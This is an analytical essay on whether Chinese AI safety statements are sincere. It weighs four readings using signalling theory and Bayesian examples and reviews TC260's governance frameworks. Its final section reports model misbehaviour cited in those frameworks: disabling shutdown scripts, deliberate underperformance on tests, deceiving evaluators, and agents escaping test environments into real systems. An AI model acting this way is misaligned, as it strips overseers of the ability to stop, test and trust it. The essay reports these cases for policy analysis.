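# Is China's AI safety activity sincere? Competing readings and the evidence between them

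## The question, the Chinese actors and the competing readings

Since 2023 Chinese ministries, standards committees, scholars and companies have regularly published warnings, frameworks and pledges about dangerous AI. Some deal with everyday harms such as fraud and leaked data, and others with catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or something comparable. Analysts in China and abroad disagree about why Chinese institutions publish these documents and how far anyone outside China can rely on them.

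Two events on 14 September 2026 show why the question is hard. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the strongest official Chinese warning so far about uncontrolled AI. The framework says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models improving themselves, and that the technology might develop beyond human foresight and control. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed a call to slow AI development that Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, had made two days earlier. Guo spoke of "fearmongering", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep its chip restrictions on China, so the refusal does not prove that the warning was empty, but the warning's purpose remains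 unclear.

The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to slow AI development or what to sign with Beijing. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that China is extremely unlikely to accept real limits on its ability to close the gap with the United States, that no one could verify an agreement, and that Beijing would probably not keep to one. If that is right, an American pause would mostly give away the US lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI, interprets the record in the opposite way. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) says the Chinese government has signalled willingness to engage since at least 2017.

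Dong Ting, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would rather make sincerity matter less. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) argues that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections rather than on trust, and that AI agreements could use the same approach. Motive would still matter, because a government has to want an agreement enough to let the inspectors in.

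### Who speaks for "China"

One clause shows how a Chinese safety statement can pass from expert advisers to the Party leadership and standards-writers. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, treats this as the first hint that worries about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) were entering Chinese policy. Two years later Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. He used them again at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk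 of AI escaping human control* (2026), and TC260 wrote them into Framework 3.0 that September. The scholars who drafted the clause, Xi and the standards-writers may have had different aims in using it.

Party leaders tend to state policy in a sentence or two. Most of the detail comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, and from TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance. Companies must file a model with the CAC before public release, which gives it real power over them. TC260's texts start out voluntary. But Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation in Beijing, explained to the Carnegie Council that regulators often cite such standards in their rules, so over time companies treat them as requirements.

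TC260 also drafts with other organisations. In *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) lists the new framework's drafters, who include the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the CAC's technical centres, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, accordingly treat the previous edition as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. That makes the framework weaker evidence than a decision by the Party leadership, but much stronger evidence than an academic paper.

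The ministries have different roles in AI policy. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 about the threat that advanced American models pose to China's critical infrastructure. The industry ministry acts largely through a research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests models and brings companies together to agree on benchmarks. The science ministry sponsors ethics rules, and its vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, a former AI researcher, represented China at the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The foreign ministry addresses other governments. Sheehan notes that several parts of the state also compete to lead AI governance. An agency that announces a new AI danger may therefore be acting partly to claim authority over it.

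According to Sheehan, Chinese university scientists have more say over policy than their American counterparts because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less willing or less able to shape public debate. The best known are Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. China also has many AI companies, most of them quieter than the scientists. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. Kwan Yee Ng, Tse's colleague at Concordia AI, said in 2024 that the firms were largely passive about governing their own frontier risks and that state-affiliated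 industry associations were doing much more.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually suggests accidents and misbehaving systems, while "security" suggests enemies. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a model that resists its operators, a stolen database or a chatbot that criticises the Party, and readers often can't tell which from the sentence alone. TC260's catalogue of *anquan* risks in Framework 3.0 includes both models that deceive their evaluators and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips.

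Translators can therefore make a text seem closer to Western AI safety, or further from it, without making a mistake. A rule about politically sensitive content can seem to be about catastrophic risk if they write "safety" throughout, while "security" can make a warning about runaway AI easy to miss in a document that seems to be about censorship and hacking. The second problem affects TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI, which are usually translated with the word "security". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes two passages from these requirements, one on content that incites the subversion of state power and another that calls for caution with any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself.

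Sheehan gets around the problem by reading the surrounding text. Senior Party leaders had for years used a phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and he judges from context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a Party gathering that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosafety. A separate section covers the content of generative AI, and Sheehan is confident that the clause is not about such content. He thinks the leaders probably had large-scale public dangers in mind, but finds it unclear which ones. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and only a later opinion piece in the *People's Daily*,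 the Party's newspaper, came close to discussing frontier AI.

### Four readings

On the sincere-concern reading, Chinese safety moves come from real worry about catastrophic risk. Ng holds a moderate form of this view. She told the Carnegie Council that social stability and economic growth both drive Chinese AI policy, but that people often overlook another driver, genuine concern about AI safety, which she tied to national security and the protection of Chinese citizens. The best reason to believe the sincere-concern reading is timing. In 2021, two years before the first safety summit made such warnings diplomatically useful, Wen Gao co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. He and his colleagues argued that without sufficient countermeasures, the default result would be catastrophic. Gao directs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo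 on AI. MIRI relies on the large number of official quotations, but these are weaker support because nearly all the government statements in its collection come from speeches and declarations for international audiences.

The diplomatic reading begins with that last fact. On this reading, China's moves serve chiefly to win standing, partners and a seat where governments write the rules. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest come close to it in one case, the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they judged that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* they added that Beijing gives frontier safety a lower priority than AI development and economic growth. The reading is strong because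 the gestures demand little of China. The declaration it signed at Bletchley placed no new requirement on anyone, and Chinese officials had repeatedly voiced concern about exclusion from international governance, so even a government with no fear of runaway AI would have had good reason to sign.

The slow-the-rival reading, on which the moves serve chiefly to hold back American AI, has fewer careful defenders. Donald Trump comes closest, having called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But his claim is about who benefits, and China could benefit from a plan it had no part in. The argument for the reading is that a halt hurts the leader most, and a country that is behind loses nothing by asking for one. Chinese writers make the same accusation against Washington. In *How US AI executives' calls for a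 safety slowdown*, reporters for the state-run Global Times (2026) attribute those calls to a wish to keep market dominance. Some of the Chinese observers in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* see a longer pattern, in which the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is overwhelming. In September 2026 Beijing refused an offer from an American laboratory, which is some evidence against the slow-the-rival reading, since a government eager to slow such laboratories might have been expected to welcome it.

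Alex Colville makes the best case for the political-control reading, in which the danger from AI is chiefly a threat to Party rule and social order. Writing for the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, Colville bases the argument on the standards a model must meet before launch rather than on pledges. The standards released in March 2025 list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One set of sample questions tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. The argument is strong because it rests on what the state makes companies do. It is weaker on how regulation is changing. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) agree that the early rules served information control, but they report that regulators have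 since applied the same tools to companion chatbots and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

An official can hold several of these motives at once. A system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control, so even a leader who cares only about Party rule has a reason to fear it. Most of the statements so far are also easy to make whether or not they are true, and all four readings predict many statements of this kind.

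### How the debate began

The argument took its present shape in 2023. Ng recalled that after the release of ChatGPT, some influential people framed AI as a zero-sum contest between China and the West, and claimed that China did not care about frontier risks or was unlikely to act on them. The claim was immediately relevant because British officials and experts were debating that summer whether to invite China to the Bletchley summit.

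Concordia AI replied in October with a report, *State of AI Safety in China*, which ran to more than 150 pages instead of the expected 50 or so. It covered only risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control, and found that Chinese laboratories were publishing on many of them. It concluded that China had invested more in reducing these risks than Western commentators supposed, and that this made international coordination more feasible. But it also found that regulators were not yet using their register of algorithms against frontier risks, though Ng and Tse thought they could. Concordia AI was an interested party that had argued publicly for China's place at the summit, and it checked its account with experts in China before publishing.

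In 2024 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focused on China's competence, not its motives. They thought an AI catastrophe was disproportionately likely to begin in China because of the Party's drive to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. They also argued that countries slightly behind in a technology race tend to take the greatest risks to catch up. All of this could be true even if every Chinese official were sincere. However, much of their evidence came from industrial accidents, COVID-19, space and biotechnology rather than AI, and they acknowledged that some safety awareness was emerging in the Chinese field.

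Wasil and Durgin's study, from June of that year, compared statements by Chinese and American experts. Prominent people in both countries worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, and about systems that escape human control. Unlike the American material, the Chinese material also covered speech the Party forbids. Wasil and Durgin specifically searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, using terms such as the Chinese for "existential risk", so they could show that such views existed but not how common they were. They attributed existential worries to an influential minority of Chinese scholars.

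In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) addressed a different weakness, the chance that speakers tailor their words to foreigners. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and excluded international declarations. American and Chinese texts overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. The agreement they stress concerns topics such as algorithmic transparency and system reliability, which is quite different from a shared fear of catastrophe.

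In August 2024 Sheehan argued that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. He traced the concern from elite scientists into policy. Yao and Xue had joined Western AI pioneers in a paper warning of possible human extinction, and within a year the Third Plenum had its clause on supervising AI. But he wrote that it remained to be seen whether China's presence at Bletchley reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering", and he stressed that Chinese leaders feared falling further behind the United States at least as much as they feared the technology. He thought a stronger signal would be a Chinese institution like the British and American safety institutes, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Beijing had announced no such institution when he wrote. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared six months later.

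## What would make a safety statement count as evidence

An act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere government would have been less likely to do it. Sheehan thought a Chinese safety institute would be a stronger signal than attending a summit, but analysts still disagreed about Beijing's motives after the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared. A government that only wanted to be included in international discussions might well have founded such a body too. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to sellers and armies, and much of what they found applies to AI.

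### Talk that costs nothing

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as plain conversation that binds nobody and leaves everyone's payoffs unchanged. A minister who tells a foreign summit that AI must stay under human control is engaging in cheap talk, because saying so is equally easy whether or not the minister believes it. Cheap talk can still be true and informative, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that it is more informative when speaker and listener want similar things.

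In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose a government's real worry about catastrophic AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a foreign listener wants to match its response (invitations, say, or concessions) to that number. If the government wants the same match, it can report the number and the listener can believe it. But if the government always wants a response 0.1 higher than that number, exact reports stop working, because the government would inflate them and the listener would discount them.

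In the simplest version of the model, the government can credibly send only two vague messages: "some worry" for values below 0.3 and "great worry" for values above. A government at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4. The listener responds to the first message with 0.15 and the second with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. Both responses miss 0.4 by the same amount, so the government gains nothing by sending the wrong message. Once the gap between the two sides' aims reaches 0.25, messages carry no information, which game theorists call babbling. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, talk does no better than babbling when interests are directly opposed.

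Vague official language about taking AI risk seriously is not evidence of bad faith, because a sincere government would also use it if its aims only partly overlapped with its listeners'. A statement's credibility also depends on its subject. Beijing and Washington would both lose if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, so a Chinese warning about that is more credible than a Chinese view on how fast American laboratories should develop AI.

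Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes it as a distinction between signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", and indices, which take too many resources to fake or are too integral to the actor's make-up. An AI company's promise to put safety first is a signal, while the share of its computing power that goes to safety research is an index. The test questions that Colville studied come close to being an index of what Chinese regulators care about, because the regulators wrote them for companies to use rather than to impress foreigners. Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, as a laboratory could by publishing more safety papers if it knew outsiders were counting them.

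### Sinking costs and tying hands

Later scholars mostly speak of "costly signals" where Jervis spoke of indices. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways to send one. Leaders sink costs when they incur them up front, for instance by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they ensure they will face costs later if they break their word, usually by committing themselves in front of an audience that will punish them.

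Dario Amodei's account of Anthropic's early history offers an AI example of a sunk cost. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he says the company held back a version of Claude in 2022 for fear of starting an arms race, and lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. If so, nothing Anthropic did afterwards could recover that loss, although outsiders have to take his word for the motive. A company would tie its hands if it published a rule to stop training whenever a model crossed a stated danger threshold, and gave customers and regulators the means to punish a breach. An honest company loses nothing by making this promise, since it intends to comply anyway.

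In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. He acknowledged that real cases do not always follow this logic. He was also writing mainly about threats, whereas a safety pledge is a promise of restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that such promises are harder to make credible. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but hawkish voters have little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to a rival. Experiments have found that the penalty for broken assurances is weaker or absent. In China, where voters cannot remove the leadership, the closest equivalent to tying hands is probably an instruction to officials and companies that would be awkward to reverse.

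*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types of costly signal. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the yearly running costs of a testing laboratory. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word, as with a deposit. In Quek's experiments, signals using sunk costs, tied hands or installment costs were more credible than free signals only when the cost was high, while reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, not whether senders were telling the truth, but they suggest that a small safety office may be no more credible to foreign observers than a speech.

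The cost of a signal can also be a misleading guide to sincerity. Yoder points out that a signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs would do little, because an aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, so it would bear the same costs and wait.

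The argument also applies to China. Yoder writes that rising states have strong reasons to cooperate while they are weak, whatever they intend to do later, and that American observers faced this problem with China in the early 2000s. If Beijing hoped to overtake American laboratories during a pause, it would have reason to spend a good deal on safety to bring the pause about.

### Signals read across borders

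*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, applies this theory to AI. It treats public commitments to test models as a way of tying hands. It classes registration requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, systems that account for AI chips in data centres as installment costs, and work on more interpretable models as a reducible cost.

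China's register of algorithms already counts as a costly signal under this scheme. But a government that wanted only to control information would also have good reason to build one, so the register shows that Beijing cares about something, but not whether that is safety.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries. Patell and Guest give an example. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated a private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power. Western readers can make the same mistake by treating a Chinese start-up's safety pledge as a signal from the Chinese state.

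A signal can also harm its sender more than intended. CSET notes that American statements about "democratic AI" convey a commitment to certain values, but may alienate partners who do not share them and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. Officials who lack technical context may misjudge the signals they see. Openness about AI systems can also conflict with keeping them secure.

Foreign readers can also misread Chinese statements. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, found that the foreign ministry's own English translations vary in quality and are often based on edited paraphrases of what a leader said. Some may depart from the Chinese on purpose. Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* describes a study that accuses several influential China specialists of relying on a narrow set of sources and taking them out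 of context, even though all are proficient in Mandarin. This fits Jervis's central finding about perception, which Snyder summarizes as decision-makers tending to see what they expect to see.

The level at which a message appears can also carry meaning. Research published by The Diplomat (2025) on the dispute over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan found that Chinese signals rose in calibrated steps, from bilateral warnings to statements at the United Nations, then to military demonstrations and suspended cooperation. American signals showed no such order, partly because members of Congress spoke for themselves. An American used to uncoordinated signals may miss the significance of a Chinese warning that moves from a standards committee to a Party leader's speech.

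### Two acts, with numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how much an act should change an observer's confidence in each reading. The observer multiplies the starting probability of each reading by the probability of the act under that reading, then rescales the results to add up to one. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the sincere-concern, diplomatic and slow-the-rival readings and gives each a starting probability of one third. All the numbers here are invented.

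Suppose a sincere government would found a safety body with probability 0.9, as would one that wanted diplomatic standing, while one that wanted to slow its rival would do so with probability 0.6. If the three readings start out equally likely, their probabilities after the founding are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The founding is weak evidence against the slow-the-rival reading, but it doesn't help an observer distinguish sincerity from diplomacy.

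Now suppose the government instead accepts foreign inspection of its AI laboratories. Say the probability of its agreeing is 0.30 if its concern is sincere and 0.05 under each of the other two readings. If the three readings start out equally likely, the probability of sincere concern rises to 0.75 and that of each alternative falls to 0.125. Inspection is less likely than a new safety body under every reading, but it is much better evidence because it is six times as likely under sincere concern as under either alternative.

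If a sincere government and a diplomatic one are equally likely to give speeches about loss of control, even a hundred such speeches don't make either reading more likely. MIRI's reliance on the number of official quotations has this problem. Conclusions also depend on starting beliefs, so two careful people can see the same strong evidence and still disagree about which reading is more likely. For example, a sceptic who gives sincere concern only a 10 per cent chance, and splits the rest equally among the other readings, should raise it to 40 per cent after the government accepts an inspection.

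### What each reading predicts

Speeches and new institutions fit all four readings, so the useful evidence is behaviour that would differ depending on which reading is right. The table shows the behaviour one would expect if each motive were dominant.

| Evidence | Sincere concern | Diplomatic | Slow the rival | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Steady money for testing dangerous capabilities, including work that gets no publicity | Money for conferences, secretariats and training for partner countries | Little for safety at home, much for catching up | Money for content filters and monitoring |
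| Binding rules | Duties on the most capable models, even when they delay a launch | Voluntary principles that other states can endorse | Light rules at home, strict proposals for the world's leading models | Duties that depend on a service's public reach and political content |
| Enforcement | Regulators hold back dangerous models, including those of favoured companies | Rare, and visible to foreigners when it happens | Rare against Chinese developers | Frequent, and aimed at speech and social unrest |
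| Disclosure of incidents | Companies must report to regulators, who warn other countries of shared dangers | Officials publicise cases that reflect well on China | Foreign accidents get attention and Chinese ones do not | Reports go up to the Party and stay secret |
| Messages to domestic audiences | Officials and engineers hear the same warnings as foreigners | Warnings appear mainly at summits and in English | Foreigners hear "slow down" while Chinese companies hear "speed up" | Warnings stress subversion, disorder and hostile foreign influence |
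| Reciprocal limits | Interest in mutual limits, provided China can check the other side | Broad declarations without checks | Limits that bind the leader hardest | Resistance to outside scrutiny and insistence on each state's control of its own AI |

No row separates all four readings. Domestic messages are useful for testing the diplomatic and slow-the-rival readings, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues were right to leave international declarations out of their comparison. They are less useful for separating sincere concern from political control, since both would lead officials to warn their own side. Enforcement separates those two better, as long as one looks at what the regulator punished. If the regulator delays a model that answers political questions correctly but gives too much help with pathogens, information control is a poor explanation.

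A sincere government might tell its own regulators about an AI accident but hide it from a rival that could exploit the weakness. Failing to disclose accidents to other countries is therefore much weaker evidence of insincerity than having no domestic requirement to report them.

### Mixed motives and low priorities

The calculation above assumes that only one reading can be true, but officials can hold several of these motives at once. Yoder compares the observer's problem to an equation with two unknowns. China's push for control of the South China Sea could reflect a desire for natural resources, military power, control of trade or national pride, and what it means for the United States depends on which matters most to Beijing.

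American AI companies face the same suspicion. Dave Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model on safety grounds, some sceptics wondered whether it simply lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. Commercial motives like these don't rule out sincere concern about safety, but they make such acts fairly likely even without it, so the acts are weaker evidence of sincerity.

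When a government's motives are mixed, it is more useful to ask whether it would have done the same thing, in the same form, without any fear of catastrophe. The details of a policy can help answer that. Suppose a Chinese testing rule contains a thousand questions about politics and a demanding test for self-replication. Information control would explain the political questions but not the self-replication test.

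Whether officials sincerely believe in the danger is also a separate question from how much they would give up to reduce it, which is a matter of priority. China's founding AI strategy, in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, calls for greater productive forces, national power and competitiveness. An official can accept that mission and still fear losing control of AI, just as a transport minister can care about road deaths without imposing a speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour. Singer, Elmgren and Guest's claim that Beijing ranks frontier safety below development and growth is about priority, so it is compatible with the sincere-concern reading.

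Costly signals do not measure sincerity and priority separately. A ministry that would delay a model by a month to test it, but not by a year, seems sincere if the test takes a month and insincere if it takes a year. The best test of a sincere but low-priority concern is therefore a measure that barely slows growth and brings little praise, such as a confidential reporting line for dangerous model behaviour, because an actor with no real concern has little reason to adopt it. For someone negotiating a treaty, though, low priority may be almost as bad as insincerity, because in both cases the other side may drop the agreement once keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

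### Why a refusal proves little

A government may also believe in the danger, treat it as a priority and still refuse to make a sacrifice because it distrusts the country asking for it. Yoder argues that this is common when states try to reassure each other. Military restraint, for example, leaves even a peaceful state more exposed to third parties and to the state it is trying to reassure. Honest states therefore tend to send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy.

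Inspection of AI exposes a country in a similar way. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows about are safe from its point of view and that no powerful hidden systems exist. Inspecting the known systems could reveal how to build more capable models, and checking for hidden ones might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. They are writing about inspections of the United States, but a Chinese official would have the same worries. The official would also worry that the inspectors might work for a government that restricts China's supply of chips and would like to know how many it has.

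This is why the example gave a sincere government only a 0.30 chance of accepting inspection. Its chance of refusing was 0.70, compared with 0.95 for each of the others. A refusal therefore lowers the probability of sincere concern only from one third to about 0.27, whereas an acceptance raises it to 0.75. If sincere governments accepted nine times out of ten, a refusal would lower the probability to 0.05. Anyone who treats a refusal as proof of bad faith is assuming, usually without saying so, that a sincere government would almost certainly have accepted.

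Several refusals are not necessarily strong evidence either, because the same distrust may lie behind all of them. But an insincere government would also cite distrust as an excuse. A counter-offer is more informative than the stated reason for refusing, especially if it proposes checks that reveal less and apply equally to both sides.

Domestic safety measures are even more informative, because they require no trust in a rival. Suppose a sincere government would fund serious domestic testing for dangerous capabilities with probability 0.8, and the other two kinds of government would do so with probability 0.4. If an observer were sure that no such testing existed, the probability of sincere concern would fall from one third to about 0.14, a much larger drop than after a refused inspection.

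## What Chinese regulators and the security ministry call the risk

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is one of the most detailed official accounts of AI risk in Chinese. The committee has published an edition every September since 2024. It writes mainly for Chinese regulators and engineers, so it has less to gain from exaggerating the danger than a diplomat at a summit does. The three editions also show what the drafters added each year as AI advanced.

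### From a future AI to existing models

In its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' summary. Many readers would associate this scenario with Western AI safety researchers. But the edition concentrated on flaws inside AI systems and on risks from their use, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

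Version 2.0, which came a year later, describes a scenario in which an AI's intelligence makes a sudden "leap", larger than anyone expected, and the AI then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. It adds the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and an appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with loss of control and asks that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", presumably ways to cut a system off at once.

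Version 2.0 also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. TC260 feared that terrorists could get such knowledge from AI systems that look up documents while they answer, and it proposed that developers keep sensitive material in these fields out of their training data. Some of its other remedies were weak. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, can pass their defects on to every product built from them, but TC260 proposed only that developers assess this risk better.

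TC260 warns of self-accelerating AI, or "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in one sentence of the preface to version 3.0, asking readers only to pay attention and be vigilant. It is more concrete later, when it lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among ordinary model faults, just after fabricated answers and malicious prompts. It says that to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. The model may even "actively deceive evaluators" (主动欺骗评测人员), hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

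TC260 supports this with cases from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some also broke out of their test environments to raise their scores and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can control and interrupt these models, and whether safety tests still work.

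The largest change across the three editions concerns AI that obtains outside resources on its own. In 2024 TC260 could not rule out that AI would do this in the future. By 2026 the committee listed this behaviour among the faults of existing models.

TC260 doesn't name the models. The break-out resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. But a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got round a British test environment in August, and readers can't learn that from the framework. The committee may have wanted to spare Chinese companies, or just to keep a technical document neutral.

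Wen attributes the new emphasis to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that act. Version 3.0 has an appendix on agents that is three times as long as its appendix on grading risks. TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task could "spontaneously" form the intention to attack a computer network and then carry out the attack.

### Innovation first

TC260 calls for shared guidelines on catastrophic risk in the opening statement of principles, near the end of a very long sentence. It asks people to "actively study" (积极研究) such guidelines, which is weaker than asking anyone to adopt them, and it sets no deadline. Earlier in the same sentence, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation "the first priority" (第一要务), gives development and safety equal weight, and describes preventing risk as both the starting point and the goal. Every ministry can find something to quote in a sentence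 like this, so "first priority" is weaker evidence of the drafters' real ranking than it seems.

In its more specific principles, TC260 asks regulators to be tolerant of new technology and to use "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies can make mistakes without the usual consequences. It also asks for prompt action against any risk to the public, to national security or to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展).

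Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk. TC260 accuses "individual countries", which must mainly mean the United States, of using technological monopoly and export controls to "maliciously" cut off the global AI supply chain. The danger here is that China will have too little AI, rather than AI it cannot control. The entry seems odder in English than in Chinese, where the word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

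TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards, which suits Chinese companies that publish their weights. More surprisingly, it also says that users of open models can remove or weaken the safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy. China's AI industry relies heavily on open-weight models, so a committee writing only to promote Chinese AI could have left these problems out.

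TC260 asks for international cooperation, with a role for the new World AI Cooperation Organization, and for an end to chip restrictions. It does not ask American laboratories to slow down. This fits the diplomatic reading and gives very little support to the reading that China's safety activity is meant to slow a rival.

Two weeks before the release, Wang Lihong of the CAC gave Chinese state television a shorter list of dangers, which TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reproduces. She began with the technology's inherent weaknesses, then named leaps in model capability, with "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) now appearing. After these came fast-changing applications, misuse that disturbs social order and ethics, and "technological hegemony". The order may not be a ranking, but the CAC is China's chief online censor, and if its concern were simply political control, one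 would expect its official to begin with subversion.

### Guidance, and the rules that followed

Like TC260's other texts, the framework starts out as voluntary guidance. Wen told CCTV that regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) translates his word as "benchmark". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly called version 1.0 a "toolbox" whose main value lay in preparing more detailed rules.

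Some of those rules came quickly. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help turn these levels into a formal standard.

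Rules about loss of control have developed more slowly. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the guidelines do not explicitly cover frontier risks, although the reporting channels they establish could eventually help in a catastrophe. The newsletter also reports that a 2025 revision of existing legislation gave AI developers no new binding duties.

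In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents that are more specific than the framework but lack the force of a regulation. The Straits Times reports that under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and users should have the final word over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. The phrase probably refers to something more modest than the framework's power-seeking AI, such as an agent that deletes files and ignores an order to stop. But the remedies overlap, because a developer that cannot interrupt a misbehaving office assistant will not be able to interrupt a more dangerous system.

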